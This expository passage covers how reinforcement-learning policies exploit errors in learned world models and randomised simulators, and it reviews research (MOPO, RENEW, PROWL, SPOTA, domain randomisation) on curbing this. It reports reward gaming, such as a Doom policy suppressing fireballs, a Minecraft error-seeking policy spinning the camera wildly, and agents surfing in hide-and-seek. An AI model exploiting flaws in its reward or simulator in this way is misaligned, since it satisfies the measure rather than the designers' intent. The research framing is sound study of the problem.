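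The best controller was trained in a model made deliberately less faithful. It used *τ* = 1.15, which distorts the odds that the network learned, whereas *τ* = 1 leaves them unchanged. The distortion probably helps for the same reason that random starting distances defeat the cart's dash through the wall. A policy that suppresses fireballs has to steer the network through a particular sequence of states, and random draws interrupt that sequence.

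Choosing the temperature required tests in the real game, because 0.1 scored highest of the five in the learned model but lowest in the game itself. Five hundred games of Doom are quick to run, but five hundred trials on a robot might take weeks. The score of 1,092 may also be slightly too high, since it is the best of five. Its lead over the controller from *τ* = 1 is about three standard errors, so luck in the 100 games is unlikely to explain it, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

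### Keeping search away from bad predictions

Later researchers tried to stop policies from benefiting from bad predictions. One method is to start each imagined run from a recorded real state and continue it for only a few steps, which gives errors less time to compound. Another is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from the same data. They tend to disagree more where data is scarce, so disagreement is a sign that a prediction may be unreliable.

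*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three methods from 2020 and 2021 that make the agent more cautious. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the models in its ensemble disagree. MOReL ends an imagined run when uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data, without measuring uncertainty.

These methods leave the gaps in place and reduce the reward for exploiting them. If an exploit gains *g* per step where the networks disagree by *u*, a penalty of *λu* makes its net reward negative as long as *λu* is greater than *g*. The same penalty discourages legitimate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a large *λ* makes the agent too cautious. The method also fails where all the networks make the same mistake, which can happen because they share their training data.

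### Repairing a learned model

RENEW instead tries to correct the predictions. Its three authors also worked on the theorem that exploitable policies are nearly inevitable, and they present RENEW as a way to reduce exploitation rather than abolish it. A judge looks at two imagined transitions and says which is physically more plausible. If the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, it predicts that the judge will choose the first with probability

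*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

Suppose a model of a maze gives a probability of 0.6 to walking through a wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. The model predicts only a 25% chance that the judge will prefer stopping. When the judge does prefer stopping, training shifts the model's probabilities towards it. The judge must be asked which run is more realistic, because a judge asked to pick the more successful run might choose the walk through the wall, which reaches the goal sooner.

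Each answer carries very little information. In small puzzle games, learning the rules from scratch took about a million comparisons to do as well as ordinary training on a thousand recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and asks mostly about situations where an ensemble of three networks disagrees. The next table shows the share of moves in a maze that the model predicts correctly, before and after a repair with 1,600 comparisons:

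| Maze | Before repair | Situations chosen evenly | Situations chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW removed between about half and three quarters of the errors, which is much more than one exploit per patch. But a maze with 400 squares and four moves from each has 1,600 possible moves, so an error rate of 5.1% would still leave about 80 wrong ones, and a single false gap in a wall is enough to create a shortcut if it is in the right place.

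Repairing a network can also make its other predictions worse. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training on evenly chosen comparisons raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. A programmer who corrects one line of a collision routine usually knows which behaviour will change, but training changes weights that affect many predictions at once, so one repair can fix a whole class of errors or make correct predictions wrong.

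The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true rules. Bhamidipaty and colleagues list tests with real people among the next steps. People would probably notice an object passing through a wall but could miss smaller errors.

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) use a second search to find the model's errors. Their model has about 1.3 billion weights and generates Minecraft video in response to a player's actions. A policy plays the real game and earns reward when the model predicts the result badly. The team then trains the model on a mixture of these failures and ordinary human play, and the policy searches for new failures.

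The policy also receives a penalty for straying from a reference policy that plays like a human. When the team made this penalty too weak, the policy exploited the reward for finding errors by spinning the camera wildly, which produced large errors that were of little use for training the model.

Güzel and colleagues ran several versions of the procedure and tested each model on failures that the other versions' policies had found. Average error on these failures fell 17%, from 0.826 before the repair to 0.685 after it. A comparison model given the same amount of extra training on games played by the reference policy reached 0.727, so about 70% of the improvement came from more ordinary data and 30% from looking for failures. On three Minecraft tasks the model had not trained on, PROWL's error was only 2.5% below the comparison model's. The team ran each version once, so chance could account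 for some of these differences.

The test on other policies' failures is good evidence that the repair covers a class of errors, because the model had never trained on those failures. It is still easier than the test that KataGo failed, which used new attackers trained against the finished defence. The equivalent test here would train a new policy against the repaired Minecraft model. RENEW and PROWL also mainly measure prediction errors, so it is unclear how much an agent could still raise its score by exploiting the remaining errors.

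### Randomised simulators

A hand-written robot simulator has parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays. *Domain randomisation* draws new values for each training run, so that a policy can't rely on one setting. The idea goes back at least to 1995, when Jakobi and two colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors.

Adding noise at every step protects a policy against different errors than setting a parameter at random once per run. Suppose a simulated motor runs 1% too fast or too slow, at random and independently, at each of 100 steps. The errors mostly cancel, and the distance covered is typically off by about 0.1%. If the motor instead runs 1% too fast throughout, the distance is off by the full 1%. Step-by-step noise stops a policy from relying on exact sensor readings, but because it mostly averages out, it hardly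 prepares the policy for a friction coefficient that is wrong for the whole run.

The optimizer's curse also makes scores from a limited number of random simulators optimistic. In 2018 Muratore, Treede and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, brought a measure of this effect into robotics under the name *simulation optimisation bias*. Let *J*(*θ*) be the average score of policy *θ* over the whole range of simulators. They defined the bias of a trained policy *θ*ᶜ as its shortfall from the best possible average:

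*G* = max *J*(*θ*) − *J*(*θ*ᶜ).

A year later, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, renamed this quantity the *optimality gap*. They kept the older name for the amount by which the best score on *n* sampled simulators, *Ĵₙ*, overstates the best possible average:

*b* = E[max *Ĵₙ*(*θ*)] − max *J*(*θ*),

where E means the average over all the samples that might have come up. Neither quantity can be negative.

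Suppose half of all floors are rough and half are slippery. A fast gait scores 10 on rough floors and 0 on slippery ones, an average of 5. A careful gait scores 6 on both, so it is the better choice on average. A team that trains on one random floor gets a rough one half the time, and in that case it picks the fast gait.

| Floors in training | Average of best simulated scores | Overstatement *b* | Average shortfall *G* |
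|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The overstatement cannot rise as the team adds floors. A gait's average score over three floors equals the mean of its average scores on the three possible pairs, and no single gait can beat gaits chosen separately for each pair. But the shortfall can rise for a while, because with three floors, two rough ones are enough to favour the fast gait, and at least two are rough half the time. With very many floors, both the overstatement and the shortfall approach zero.

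### A rule for when to stop training

The 2018 algorithm, SPOTA, estimates the shortfall, because computing it exactly would require the best possible policy and an unlimited number of simulators. It stops training when the estimate is low enough.

SPOTA first trains a candidate policy on a set of random simulators. It then draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. It runs the candidate and each reference in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and the same noise, and records how much worse the candidate performs. It resamples these differences many times to calculate an upper limit for their average at a chosen confidence level. If the limit is below a threshold, training stops. Otherwise SPOTA starts again with more simulators, for example twice as many.

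The comparison favors the references, because each was trained on the simulators used to compare it with the candidate. If training were perfect, the estimated shortfall would on average be at least as large as the true one. In practice, training can get stuck, and a poor reference makes the candidate look better than it is. SPOTA partly corrects for this by counting a difference as zero when the reference scores lower than the candidate. The method also needs a lot of simulated data. With ten references, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the data goes into training the policy that the robot will use.

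Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on a simulated robot arm that has to keep a ball at the centre of a plate. On their scale, a total above 350 means excellent control and a total below 100 means complete failure. The upper limit on one policy's shortfall was about 55. That policy worked across a wide range of settings but failed on some, such as very slippery plates combined with long delays.

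The limit applies only to simulators drawn from the same range. To test policies outside that range, the team trained them in one physics engine, Vortex, and ran them in another, Bullet, after matching the two engines' settings as closely as they could. The learned policies still did worse in Bullet, but those from randomised training lost less performance than the one trained on a single setting. A classical controller, which the team had calculated from simplified equations of motion, did well in both engines. It had never trained in either, so it couldn't have adapted to their peculiarities. This suggests that part of the learned policies' loss came from fitting Vortex too closely. However, the classical controller did badly when the team added delays that its equations left out.

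### When randomisation provably works

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that a policy trained only in randomised simulators can come close to the best policy for the real system. They assume that the real system is one of *M* known simulators, though nobody knows which, and that training finds the policy with the best average score across them. The policy can also remember what has happened so far.

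The proof begins with an argument about averages. Suppose some policy loses at most *C* in each of the *M* simulators, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Then the policy with the best average score also loses at most *C* on average, so its losses add up to at most *MC*. No loss is negative, so its loss in any one of them, including the real system, is at most *MC*.

Memory helps a policy keep *C* small. A cart, for example, can brake once, see how far it slides and then drive to suit the floor. The test takes a little time at the start, but the cart makes up for it over a long run. In general, the loss over *H* steps grows at most roughly in proportion to √*H*. For a run a hundred times as long, this bound is about ten times as large in total, or a tenth as large per step. If the simulators are easy to tell apart, the loss grows even more slowly.

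The first condition is that the system can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. If a braking test can send the cart over a cliff, the loss may be proportional to *H*. When parameters such as friction can take any value in a range, there must also be a fair chance of drawing a simulator close to the real system, because the bound on the loss is divided by that chance. If ten parameters must each land in the right fifth of their range, the chance is about one in ten million. Adding parameters to cover more possible errors can therefore make the guarantee useless, even if the policy works well in practice.

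The assumption that the set contains the real system is the hardest to accept. If every model leaves something out, no set of simulators contains the real system. If the nearest simulator in the set is slightly wrong at every step, the policy may lose a little at every step, and the total loss can again grow in proportion to *H*.

### Transfer to real machines

Robots have nevertheless worked after training in simulators their makers knew were inaccurate. Muratore and colleagues report that policies trained with SPOTA in 2019 ran without further training on two laboratory devices, one that tilts a plate to balance a ball and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier cases. In 2016 Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a drone's controller entirely on computer-generated images with highly varied scenery, and it transferred to real flight. In 2018 OpenAI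 trained a controller for a robot hand that turns objects in its fingers, in a simulator that randomized friction and appearances.

These results are the best practical evidence for sceptics of the systematic reading. The simulators had many gaps and the policies came from extensive search, yet the behaviour that scored well in simulation also worked on the machine. None of the three projects used real trials to train its policy, but they did use real measurements. Chen and colleagues write that engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system first, so that random variations of the calibrated simulator are likely to cover the real system.

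Supporters of the systematic reading can reply that randomisation covers only the variations somebody listed, which is probably why it didn't stop the hide-and-seek agents from surfing. Policies trained with randomisation in Vortex also did worse in Bullet. But a listed variation can sometimes protect against an unlisted error with similar effects. In the test with two engines, randomising the parameters reduced the loss in performance from switching engines, even though that change was not on the list.

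Published successes are also weak evidence of how often transfer works because teams usually publish the version that finally succeeded, as with the case reports. To estimate a success rate, a reader would need to know how many policies the team tried on the machine, how many trials each had and what the team changed in between.

In some tasks, a policy also has little to gain from an exploit. In the ball-on-plate simulation, the reward at each step depends on how far the ball and plate are from their target and how hard the policy pushes, so it can't exceed a fixed maximum. A policy that brings the ball to the centre quickly already gets nearly all of the possible reward, and an error in the simulated physics could add very little. The policy also sends its commands through a conventional controller that moves the joints. Sims's swimmers had no such limit on their speed. Doom had a maximum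 score of 2,100, but even the best controller got only about half of that, so a policy could still gain a lot by stopping the fireballs.

An engineer who wants a working robot can choose to keep limits of this kind. They count as patches in the broad sense, and a sceptic can fairly cite them as one reason simulators are safe enough to use. But balancing a ball within such limits is weak evidence about a search for the fastest possible gait, where any simulator error that adds speed also raises the score.
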